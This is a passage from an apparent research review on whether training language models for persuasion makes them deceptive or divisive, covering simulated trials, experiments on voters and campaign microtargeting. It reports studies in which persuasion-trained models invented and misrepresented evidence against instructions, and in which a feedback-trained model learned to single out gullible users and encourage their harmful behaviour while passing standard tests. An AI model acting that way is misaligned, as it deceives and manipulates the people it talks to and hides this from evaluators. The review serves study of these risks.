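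The prosecutors did all this despite an instruction to be honest about what they presented, but the trial's design made dishonesty safe because the juror couldn't see the list of evidence and there was no defence lawyer to object. The neutral juror was also told that whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Real political audiences have journalists, rival campaigns and search engines to help them check claims, so the rise from one invented claim to six is a poor guide to what would happen in an election.

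Some of the invention may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues extracted false claims from the arguments and asked the models whether each one was true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the same set of false claims, and they made more mistakes when asked during a trial than outside it. Training for persuasion thus seems to have made the models worse at judging the evidence, particularly while they were playing the prosecutor.

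### Which tactics moved the juror

Wei and colleagues also identified which tactics were associated with success. They collected 8,800 arguments by the two models, which were either free to argue in any way, told to use a single tactic, or given the full list of tactics. Another language model then checked each argument for 42 tactics, of which the researchers class 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. In a sample of 30 arguments, human readers agreed with 95% of the model's judgments about the misaligned tactics.

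A simple correlation between tactics and belief could mislead. Suppose prosecutors invent evidence mainly when the case is weak. Inventing evidence would then go along with a low belief in guilt, even if it helped every time. To avoid this, the researchers calculated

r = corr(x − a − b, y − a′ − b′).

Here x is 1 if an argument uses the tactic and 0 if it doesn't, and y is the juror's final belief in guilt. The terms a and a′ remove typical differences between models and sets of instructions, and b and b′ remove typical differences between cases. The result shows whether the juror was more convinced of guilt than usual when the argument used the tactic more than usual for that case, model and set of instructions.

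Misrepresenting evidence, dictating the juror's belief and inventing evidence had some of the strongest positive correlations. They were also the tactics that training had increased most. But several acceptable tactics had positive correlations as well, including logical argument and anchoring, which means fixing the listener's attention on a first piece of information. Honest persuasion would also have earned reward. (When Wei and colleagues penalized the misaligned tactics, the models used them less but became less persuasive.)

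These are correlations, so a tactic may only have appeared alongside whatever convinced the juror. For example, a forceful argument might both dictate a conclusion and present the evidence well.

The list of 42 tactics does not include setting one group against another. The closest misaligned tactics are threats and "social punishment", which means using group pressure to make someone conform. The list also includes building an alliance through words like "we" and "us", and appealing to fear or anger, but the researchers class both as acceptable. A prosecutor could have called everyone in the accused's neighbourhood a thief, and the probes might have recorded nothing worse than an appeal to fear.

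The study therefore demonstrates deception and pressure rather than hostility between groups. It supports the claim that reinforcement learning can make a successful tactic common, even if the instructions forbid it. But a trial with one juror and one or two defendants offers little chance to test whether divisive messages succeed.

### Audiences of one

A model that talks to people individually can also learn to treat them differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an early experiment. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the users asked about controversial political topics in ways that revealed their opinions. The model tended to agree with them even before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly with the most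 extreme views.

Agreeing with a user isn't necessarily divisive, even if the user holds extreme views about, say, the tax rate. But if the user believes that followers of some religion are a danger to everyone else, enthusiastically endorsing that belief is divisive, even though the model has only repeated what the user said.

In another task, users described personal problems such as drug use. Some rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, and others rewarded good advice. The background information contained hints about which users were gullible. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for toxicity and flattery often showed no problem with the trained models.

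The researchers wrote the hints and decided which users would reward bad advice, so the experiment shows that a model can find such users if they exist, but not how common they are.

This ability could matter a great deal for divisive messages. El and Zou's models wrote one statement for all twenty voters, so a phrase that pleased two of them and repelled the rest would have lost. In the theory of strategic extremism, a private channel to supporters makes extreme positions advantageous, and a chatbot talks to every user privately. If 2% of its users rewarded contempt for another group, it could learn to express contempt only to them. The share of divisive messages across all its conversations would then rise by at most two percentage points.

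### Less alarming training runs

Training for persuasion doesn't always produce such obvious misconduct. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to argue for claims drawn mostly from online debates. The listener, Llama-3.1-8B, rated its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, and the reward depended on how favourable that rating was after the argument. In three-round conversations, training increased the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

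When Cheng and You sorted models' arguments by tactic, the most common for both smaller and larger models were evidence, credibility and the likely impact of a proposal. This result is hard to compare with the less encouraging one from the Old Bailey study, because the two studies looked for different things. A label such as "evidence" covers invented statistics as well as true ones. The Old Bailey prosecutors also learned to convince their juror almost completely, while Cheng and You's model gained less than a fifth of a point, so its training may have been too weak to teach it many bad habits.

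Their results also depended heavily on the listener. Before any training, the same small model shifted Llama by 0.21 points and another listener, Mistral-7B, by 1.34. Training added at most 0.33 points with Mistral, so changing the listener made several times more difference than training the speaker. The win rate of divisive drafts could vary just as much between simulated audiences.

Newer methods learn more from the same conversations. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a persuader by checking the simulated listener's private belief during the conversation as well as at the end. This persuader did substantially better than models trained on the outcome alone. It also learned, without being told to, to find out what the listener thought before trying to change it. A campaign could use this skill to answer a voter's real doubts or to discover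 whom the voter resents, and the reward would be the same in either case.

Further training to prefer persuasive arguments does not always make a model more persuasive, though. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used records of how real people's opinions changed after they read various arguments. They first trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the arguments, then trained it to prefer arguments that had changed opinions a lot over arguments for the same claim that had changed them less. The second step is close to what El and Zou did with simulated votes.

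In a test with 835 Americans and ten contested political questions, the imitating model changed opinions by 0.178 points on average, compared with 0.056 for a neutral text. Further training raised the model's effect to 0.185, but the difference was not significant. Both training steps used the same collection of arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn in the second. The researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing to write persuasive texts, which makes it an unusual starting point. They measured only changes of opinion, so the second step could have changed the tone of the texts without affecting the result.

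### How well simulated voters stand in for people

El and Zou tested one of their models on people, but only in a third task, writing adverts for electronic goods. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions that Llama had written before and after training with text feedback. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% rate among simulated customers.

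This is good evidence that simulated customers can predict which watch case advert people will prefer, but weak evidence about politics, where people disagree more and already have firmer opinions. El and Zou never showed the campaign statements to real voters. They point out that real people have other sources of information and may punish a message for being false.

El and Zou also suggest that text feedback may have taught the models to imitate the style of gpt-4o-mini, which played all the voters and may favor writing that resembles its own. In the sales and social media tasks, the advantage of text feedback mostly disappeared when gpt-4o-mini was also the model being trained. This would make sense if gpt-4o-mini had little left to learn about its own style, though El and Zou don't regard the evidence as conclusive. If this explanation is right, some of the votes in the election task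 went to statements because they sounded like gpt-4o-mini, which real voters have no particular reason to care about.

Simulated audiences are also easy to mislead. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, then argued for wrong answers over three turns. GPT-4o's share of correct answers fell from 56% to 27%. A persuader trained against such a listener will be rewarded for falsehoods, and may learn to lie more than it would with people who keep their correct beliefs.

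Some model listeners also have political leanings. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), Qwen3-8B was more likely to adopt the views of left-wing users than those of right-wing users. After further training on political articles from Wikipedia, the gap was 13.1 percentage points. After training on articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model, the gap was 1.2 points in favour of right-wing users. A campaign could therefore get different advice about which attacks work depending on the training data of its simulated voters.

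*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) is the most direct comparison between simulated and human audiences. All the models tested, including the strongest, agreed only slightly with people about which arguments were persuasive. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and to whether an argument stayed on topic, and too little to novelty and emotional engagement.

This could bias the election experiment in either direction. If divisive messages work by making people angry or afraid, simulated voters will probably respond to them less than real voters would, and training on real votes could increase populist rhetoric by more than a few percentage points. But hostility may also put off real voters more than simulated ones. Invented figures are a simpler case, because a precise number looks credible and a simulated voter can't check it.

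## Language models trained and tested on real people's opinions

Experiments with real people have found less evidence of divisive tactics than the simulations have, although the researchers also looked less hard for them. When models are trained or tested on how much they change one person's opinion about a policy, the most persuasive have usually been those that made the most factual claims, including many false ones. Appeals to the listener's group have added little to their persuasiveness.

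The main evidence comes from experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 British adults gave 76,977 responses, as some of them took part more than once. The experiments used 19 language models to argue for a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions on 707 issues.

Before and after the conversation, each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100 on whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. One policy was that Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

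### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The researchers trained a reward model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations from their first experiment. They cut each conversation off after every turn so that the reward model learned to predict the final change in opinion from an unfinished discussion. In the later experiments, the reward model chose among 12 or 20 drafts at each turn.

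With two open models from Meta, this selection added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. The smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, from a base of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform drafts, which would give the reward model less to choose from.

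They also tried imitation, which resembles the rejection fine-tuning that El and Zou used with simulated voters. They selected about 9,000 conversations in which people had changed their minds more than their background and starting opinion would predict, and trained the open models to write like the persuader. Persuasion rose by only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. A conversation's success may depend more on the person being persuaded than on the arguments, so imitating it may teach a model little. El and Zou's method partly avoids this problem because the same voters compare both drafts.

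### What the selection favoured

The open models made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation when the reward model chose their replies, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Among the commercial models in the third experiment, the number of claims rose by 0.32, just short of statistical significance, and accuracy did not change significantly.

The extra claims probably explain only a small part of the gain in persuasion. Across the different instructions researchers gave the models, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would account for roughly 0.35 of the 2.32 points. Participants also rated how much they had learned 3.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, which by a similar calculation would account for more of the gain, about 1.3 points. But people who have just changed their minds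 may also be more likely to say they learned something.

Much of what the reward model selected for is therefore still unknown. It may have scored replies higher for clearer explanations, better-chosen facts or a friendlier tone. It could also have scored them higher for blaming somebody, and the published measurements can't rule this out.

### Facts against appeals to identity

The instructions given to the models provide more direct evidence about tactics. The researchers randomly chose one of eight instructions for each conversation. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible, and the table compares the other seven with it.

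| Instruction to the model | Change in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Present facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Argue like a professional debater | +1.26 |
| Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 |
| Tell stories about people's experiences | −0.02 |
| Connect the policy to the listener's moral values | −0.78 |
| Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 |

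Researchers call the last two strategies moral reframing and deep canvassing. Both have had some success when human campaigners use them, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they may work less well for a machine, perhaps because people think it has less empathy.

The fourth instruction, the closest to an identity appeal, was to establish that the model and the listener belonged to the same community and to mention endorsements from people that community respects. On average, it made models no more persuasive than the plain instruction did, and in the third experiment, which used only commercial models, it made them 0.91 points less persuasive.

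The debating instruction comes closest to populist rhetoric. It listed thirteen kinds of argument the model could use, including appeals to populism, national greatness and a sense of crisis, alongside cost-benefit analysis and comparisons with other countries. Models given this instruction were more persuasive than those given the plain one, but they also made about two to three times as many factual claims, so the experiment can't show whether the populist appeals helped. It also can't show how often the models used them.

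The most successful instruction was to build a logical case rather than rely on emotional appeals. If stirring up anger at another group had been the easiest way to change opinions about policy, this instruction should have made the model less persuasive.

### Why the claims became less accurate

A model that has to produce more facts may run out of true ones. When told to present facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under the other instructions, it made about 9, of which 78% were accurate. It therefore made more than ten inaccurate claims per conversation when told to present facts and evidence, compared with roughly two otherwise. Across all models and instructions, 81% of claims were accurate. An automated fact-checker rated the claims, and its scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers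 on a sample of messages.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and use of personal data. It averaged 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims had no extra persuasive effect once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. In the simulated Old Bailey trials, by contrast, inventing evidence was one of the tactics most strongly associated with convincing the juror.

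### Knowing who the listener is

Personal data made little difference. Some models received the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it. In the later experiments, the researchers also used age, gender, education, ideology, party and other details to train the models and choose replies. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points. The largest gains, of about 0.9 points, came when the reward model used the personal data to choose replies for the open models.

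A system that knew someone's party could have flattered that party's supporters or attacked its rivals. If these tactics were very effective at changing opinions about policy, personalization should have helped more. The small gain suggests that the same arguments work on most people, as Hackenburg and colleagues also conclude. This is only weak evidence against strategic extremism, because that theory is mainly about who votes or gives money, and these experiments measured neither.

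Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for customized or interactive messages over a generic one on controversial American issues. In the British experiments, however, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text, so the benefit of conversation may depend on the model or the study design.

### What the study left out

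Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure hostility towards any group. After the conversation, participants rated the policy again and said whether they had enjoyed the discussion, learned a lot, heard strong arguments and felt understood. They were not asked to fill in a feeling thermometer or answer questions about parties or other social groups. The researchers searched the models' messages for factual claims but did not report a count of attacks on groups. Outsiders can't count any such attacks because the researchers have kept the transcripts unpublished to protect participants' privacy.

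A message full of facts can still be divisive, even if every fact is accurate. A model could make more factual claims that cast a group as dangerous or dishonest, and it would appear in the results only as more informative.

The reward model would have had many chances to choose divisive replies even if they were rare. If 1% of a model's drafts were divisive, then with twelve drafts at each turn, about 11% of turns would include at least one. Always picking the divisive draft would raise the share of divisive replies from 1% to 11%, and always avoiding it would cut the share almost to zero. Either could have happened in the British experiments without affecting any of the published results. The choice was also limited because all the drafts at a given turn came from the same model following the same instruction.

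The issues may have discouraged attacks because they were policies, and the researchers had removed topics that referred directly to individual people. In an election, a model could attack the candidates.

### Choosing between candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested language models during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The models followed instructions and did not learn from participants' answers, so the results are evidence about which tactics work, not about what models learn from training.

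In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. These figures come from a Cornell University account of the research, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). The models' most common tactics were being polite and providing evidence.

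Developers train their models to be polite whatever the task, so a tactic being common doesn't prove that it worked. The evidence about facts is better because the researchers told some models not to use them, which made the models far less persuasive overall, according to Waldron. The results for how people said they would vote are less consistent. In Canada, talking to a model that favoured the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his share of participants' votes by 7.2 percentage points when the model could use facts and by 2.5 points when it could not. Removing facts made no significant difference to vote choice for his rival Mark Carney or for either candidate in Poland.

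In the American experiment, some conversations were about the candidates' policies and others about their personalities. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in vote choice or in people's stated likelihood of voting. This might suggest that character attacks are not especially effective, although a conversation about personality can also consist entirely of praise.

The results on turnout are more relevant to the theory of strategic extremism. After talking to a model that favoured their own candidate, Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher and Harris supporters 2.4 points higher. The same models did not significantly change the ratings of the other candidate's supporters. The gains were larger among people who were not already certain to vote. In Canada, there was no significant overall effect on turnout.

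The American models therefore mobilized supporters without provoking opponents, as a campaign would hope to do through a private channel. Lin and colleagues had given the models different instructions for supporters and opponents. If politeness and evidence were as common in the conversations with supporters as in the others, hostility was not necessary to mobilize them. But nobody randomly assigned a hostile version, so hostility might have mobilized even more of them.

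Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more guarded than they would be outside an experiment.

### Facts don't help every model

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, cast doubt on any general rule that more facts make a model more persuasive. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, they tested seven commercial models from 2025 on the minimum wage and on college fees for immigrants without legal status. The models changed more minds than real campaign adverts did. But when the first experiment repeated, word for word, the instruction to use facts that had worked best in Britain, it did not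 make the models more persuasive overall.

The average combines very different results from individual models. In the second experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of 20.3% of participants when told to focus on information and 17.4% when simply told to persuade, compared with a control group. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the figures were 11.0% and 20.4%. Training GPT-5 on changes of opinion would presumably have moved it away from the information-focused style that made the British models so persuasive.

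Chen and colleagues had a language model compare batches of conversations and suggest tactics that might explain why some conditions were more persuasive. They merged similar suggestions into a list of ten tactics. Another model then rated 4,790 conversations for each tactic on a scale from 1 to 5, and a research assistant checked 100 of them.

The tactic most strongly associated with success was a call to action, such as asking the person to sign a petition or attend a council meeting. Each extra point on the rating for this tactic was associated with a shift 0.38 points larger on a five-point opinion scale. Rebutting the person's views was associated with a shift 0.33 points smaller, and admitting uncertainty or trade-offs with a shift 0.12 points smaller. Named sources and numbers made almost no difference.

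None of this shows what causes people to change their minds. A model might suggest a petition only after the person has started to agree, and argue back only when they resist. The tactic would then be a result of how well the persuasion was going. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend experiments that assign the tactics at random.

No tactic on Chen and colleagues' list involves setting one group against another. Because the list came from the conversations, this is weak evidence that such attacks were not an obvious reason for the models' success, even on immigration. The model that suggested the tactics looked at only ten conversations per comparison at a time and could easily have missed a rare tactic. The researchers leave the effect on polarization to future research.

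In the second experiment, the models always argued against what the participant believed. Hostile arguments are poorly suited to this setting, because an attack on people who hold the opposing view is also an attack on the participant. This may also explain why rebuttals were associated with smaller shifts in belief.

### A political forum after ChatGPT

Outside experiments, people mostly use language models to write things for other people to read. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) studied 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. The study compared the months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and used the same months a year earlier to account for seasonal changes.

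After the launch, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative. The average change was enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. But the comments also became less hostile and less toxic, with toxicity falling enough to move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile.

The measure of ideology relies on vocabulary. Democrats in Congress are more likely to use phrases such as "gun violence" and Republicans phrases such as "gas prices", so a user who starts writing more about gas prices counts as having moved to the right. One measure of tone uses a model trained on human ratings of toxicity, and the other uses a model that estimates how close a comment's language is to the word "hate". Wang and colleagues call the change in tone a fall in affective polarization, but they did not ask anyone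 how they felt about the other side, and users may have become more polite without disliking it any less.

They trace the ideological change to agreement. Comments that looked machine-written tended to echo the political position of the post they answered. Echoing a post from the commenter's own side made the comment more partisan, while echoing one from the other side made it more moderate. The first effect was stronger. The shift towards the extremes was concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed the clearest signs of AI assistance.

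This fits ChatGPT's training, which rewarded answers that human raters preferred, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In the simulated experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, training on users' approval also made a model endorse users' political views more strongly. In both cases, training on individual approval seems to have favoured agreement more than hostility, although agreeing with a post that attacks a group can still be divisive.

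The link to ChatGPT is less certain than the changes themselves. AI writing is hard to detect in short comments, and Wang and colleagues classed the 30% of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted, which must include many that people wrote alone. Toxicity also fell among the comments they classed as human. They think politer norms spread through the forum, but there could be another cause. Tempers may have cooled after the American midterm elections, which took place three weeks before ChatGPT's launch, though several of the researchers' tests suggest the elections were not the cause.

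### Private conversations and public posts

A persuader in a private conversation can be rewarded for different things than the writer of a public post. Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk and were paid, so the models did not have to compete for their attention. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the median participant typed 68 words and the median chatbot wrote 757, which is enough room for a lot of evidence. A post on a feed may have only one sentence to stop a stranger from scrolling past, and a threat might do that better than a set of figures.

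People also share posts for reasons that have little to do with being persuaded. Reposting an attack on the other party shows friends which side a person is on, even if the post contains nothing new, while a private change of opinion shows them nothing. This could help explain why, for the petitions described earlier, moral outrage was associated with more reposts but not more signatures.

The two settings also have different audiences. A persuader trying to win over an opponent has good reason not to insult the opponent's side, and will find out at once if an insult backfires. A partisan account on social media speaks mostly to people who already agree with it. They may enjoy the insult, and angry replies from everyone else may count toward the account's reward.

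The theory of strategic extremism implies that privacy could also make divisive messages more attractive to a campaign that needs its own supporters to vote or give money. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on the policy opinions of people from all sides, and Lin and colleagues measured supporters' intention to vote but didn't train a model on it. An experiment that trained a chatbot to win donations from committed supporters, then counted its attacks on other groups, would test the theory much better than either study.

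The difference between the settings may also shrink when chatbots are used outside the laboratory. David Rand, a senior author of both the British study and the three-country study, points out in Waldron's account that a chatbot can only persuade people who choose to engage with it. A campaign would have to attract those people and keep them talking. If its developers added the length of the conversation to the reward, the chatbot would learn from engagement as well as from changes of opinion, and patiently presenting the evidence might no longer earn the highest reward.

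## Political campaigns: targeting, message testing and advert delivery

Political campaigns learned from audience responses long before they had chatbots. They randomly assign people to see different adverts, measure which advert works best and spend their money on it. Published tests don't show that attack adverts reliably work better than others, but nearly all of these tests measure persuasion. Fundraising and online advert delivery give campaigns more reason to speak to their own side, and there is much less public evidence about which messages work best for those purposes.

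### How a campaign tests its adverts

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns commissioned in 2018 and 2020. The testing company, Swayable, showed each participant either one of a campaign's video adverts or an unrelated public service film, such as one about texting while driving. Participants then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate, how favourably they felt about the candidate, or both. An advert's effect is the difference in ratings between participants who saw it and those who saw the unrelated film.

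The archive covers 617 adverts and more than 500,000 participants. On average, an advert moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below presidential level and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Adverts were commonly 50% more or less persuasive than the average. If the effects follow a bell curve and a campaign could measure them perfectly, the best of five adverts would typically be about 60% more persuasive than the average.

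Real tests are less precise. In the presidential race, about 700 people saw each advert. For a yes-or-no question, a sample of that size has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, while the adverts' true effects mostly differed by a few tenths of a point. Adjusting for people's earlier political views reduces the error, but campaigns will still sometimes pick the wrong advert. In the selection formula, this noise pulls w, the chance that a divisive draft wins, towards one half. That slows the spread of divisive messages if they work, and their decline if they don't.

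Testing adverts can still be worth the money. In simulations of a Senate campaign, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing. This added about 1,600 votes for a campaign with $1 million and 15,200 for one with $5 million. These estimates assume that the effects measured in surveys all shrink by the same proportion when the adverts run in a real campaign, an assumption the researchers believe nobody has tested.

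Campaigns can also test adverts by running them. They put several versions online, count the clicks or donations, and move the budget to the most successful version. Alternatively, they can use the results to train a model that predicts which version will work best on each kind of voter.

### Persuasion, turnout, donations and clicks

A campaign may want an advert to change minds, bring supporters to the polls, raise money or get clicks, and a message that does one of these well may do another badly. Turnout and donations depend mostly on supporters, while persuasion has to work on people who don't already support the campaign. Clicks can come from anyone, including people who are only curious or annoyed.

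In a 2005 study that Hewitt and colleagues cite, the political scientist Ted Brader found that adverts that stirred enthusiasm increased political participation, while adverts that stirred fear were more likely to change vote choice. A system trained on vote choice might therefore learn to use fear more than one trained on participation would, although a frightening advert doesn't have to blame any group.

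Some of these goals also provide much better training data. Campaigns can record a click or donation within seconds, but they can't see how each person voted because the ballot is secret. In MIT News' report *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, David Rand, a co-author of one of the main targeting experiments, says that a company selling things through Facebook can see who bought them and keep improving its targeting, whereas campaigns struggle to get reliable information about attitudes and votes. This gives campaigns a reason to train on clicks and donations instead.

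Turnout is easier to check than vote choice, because American public records show who voted. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an eight-month, $8.9 million online advertising programme in five battleground states during the 2020 presidential election. The adverts urged people to vote against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. The researchers concluded that even large digital campaigns probably do little to raise one side's turnout relative to the other's. However, the programme targeted persuadable voters with moderate or low political knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if a campaign sent hostile adverts to committed supporters.

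According to *Preaching to the choirs* (2026), earlier research suggests that campaigns use online targeting to mobilize their existing voters rather than to win over new ones. Most of those studies come from the United States, where turnout is low and partisanship is strong.

### Whether attacks win

In 1999, Richard Lau and colleagues published a meta-analysis of research comparing negative and positive campaigning, which they updated in 2007. It combined 111 observational and experimental findings. According to Hewitt and colleagues' summary, negative adverts had no effect on vote choice on average.

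Results from the Swayable archive are similar for more recent adverts. Research assistants labelled about thirty features of each video, including its tone, whether it tried to make viewers angry and whether it used name-calling. They also recorded who was speaking. A Republican who endorses a Democrat, for instance, makes a kind of identity appeal to other Republicans.

Only one of 39 comparisons showed a feature having a statistically significant effect in the same direction in every set of elections where the researchers tested it. In that comparison, "pushier" adverts, which told viewers more aggressively what to do or think, made people feel more favourable towards the candidate. Pushier adverts did not reliably win more votes, and the assistants often disagreed about how pushy an advert was.

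So neither attacks nor identity appeals reliably won votes. Even together, the researchers' main set of features explained at most about a third of the variation in how adverts affected vote choice, and in some elections none of it. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that what works changes with the context. The effect of attacking a candidate's record may depend on what the rival has already said, or on that week's news. Some of the apparent changes between elections may also be due to chance, because the researchers tested many features.

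If the best message changes with the context, an average effect of zero is only partly reassuring. Suppose attacks win 60% of tests in half of all races and 40% in the other half. A researcher who pools the races will find that attacks make no difference on average. But a system that learns separately in each race will produce more attacks in the first group and fewer in the second.

Hewitt and colleagues' results are also narrower than the question about divisive messages. All the adverts supported Democrats or opposed Republicans, and the researchers excluded those meant purely to increase turnout. None of the labels recorded hostility towards a group of voters. The assistants could only label adverts that campaigns had chosen to make, so the archive can't show how much worse other adverts might have done.

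A model can also learn which attack to send to whom. Harukawa (2021) trained one on voters' responses to adverts attacking Biden, then used it to choose an attack for each person. The model's choices increased dislike of Biden by 8.7 points and reduced the intention to vote for him by 7.1 points, compared with attacks chosen at random. This suggests that training on outcomes can make attacks more damaging. Every advert in this comparison was an attack, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have chosen attacks over other messages.

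### Choosing a message for each voter

Microtargeting became notorious after the 2016 American election, when the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target voters. The firm probably exaggerated its influence, and later experiments have produced conflicting estimates of how much such targeting helps.

Ben Tappin, Rand and colleagues reported the most favourable result in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They showed video adverts about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 people and used the responses to train a model to predict which advert would work best on which people. They then gave more than 5,000 new participants the model's choice, the advert that had performed best overall, a random advert or only basic information about the policy.

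Choosing adverts by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advert, MIT News reports. Using up to four characteristics brought no further benefit. The advantage of targeting varied substantially between the two policies. In a second experiment, the model chose which issue to raise with each person. These adverts did no better than one well-tested advert for everyone, but they clearly beat adverts sent without testing or targeting, according to a passage that the law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes from the paper.

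A language model that wrote its own tailored messages was less successful. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked participants about their demographics and politics and gave some of the answers to GPT-4. The model wrote a message of about 200 words on digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. Other participants read a message tailored to the wrong characteristics or one with no tailoring.

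The general messages changed opinions by 6.20 percentage points on average, the correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. Only the wrongly tailored messages were statistically significantly less persuasive than the general ones. Giving GPT-4 more information about the reader made no clear difference.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may not depend much on who is reading. GPT-4 may also misjudge what members of a group believe, or treat every member as typical of the group. A Democrat might well be put off by a message full of Democratic clichés. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that their result does not rule out AI improving personalized persuasion.

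Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matched adverts to personality instead. In four studies with 440 to 804 British participants each, people rated ten political adverts and answered questions about their openness to new experiences. The researchers scored each advert by how much it should appeal to open people, then calculated

mismatch = |person's openness − advert's openness|,

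with both on a standardized scale. For real Facebook adverts, each additional unit of mismatch lowered the persuasiveness rating by 0.07 or 0.08, on a scale from 1 to 5. For adverts that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit more or less open people, it lowered the rating by 0.03. The effect for adverts rewritten by the older GPT-3 was smaller still and not statistically significant.

Simchon and colleagues argue that even small effects matter across a large population. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match led about 2,500 more people per 100,000 to rate an advert above the middle of the scale. But they counted those people as persuaded without measuring whether anyone's opinion had changed. Stafford re-examines the data in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* and points out that differences between the adverts, and between the people rating them,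 were far larger than the effect of matching.

### Why the targeting experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Simchon and colleagues compared well-matched adverts with badly matched ones. In the nearest comparison from the GPT-4 experiment, correctly tailored messages beat wrongly tailored ones by 1.7 points on average, but the difference was significant only on NATO. A campaign could instead send everyone its best general message, and tailoring didn't beat that in the GPT-4 experiment.

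The two experiments also tailored messages differently. GPT-4 had to predict what would persuade, say, a religious 60-year-old Republican without data on how such people had responded. Tappin's model used data from thousands of people on how similar viewers had reacted to the same adverts. This suggests that targeting can work better when it is based on people's responses than on a language model's predictions alone, although the experiments covered different policies and used different kinds of message.

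Newer studies have produced mixed results on whether tailoring messages makes them more persuasive. Personal data added little to the persuasiveness of the British chatbots described earlier, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring either. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given demographic information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters.

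Telling people that a message targets them may not do much to protect them from its influence. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which participants saw pop-up warnings with personality-matched political adverts. The matched adverts kept their persuasive advantage.

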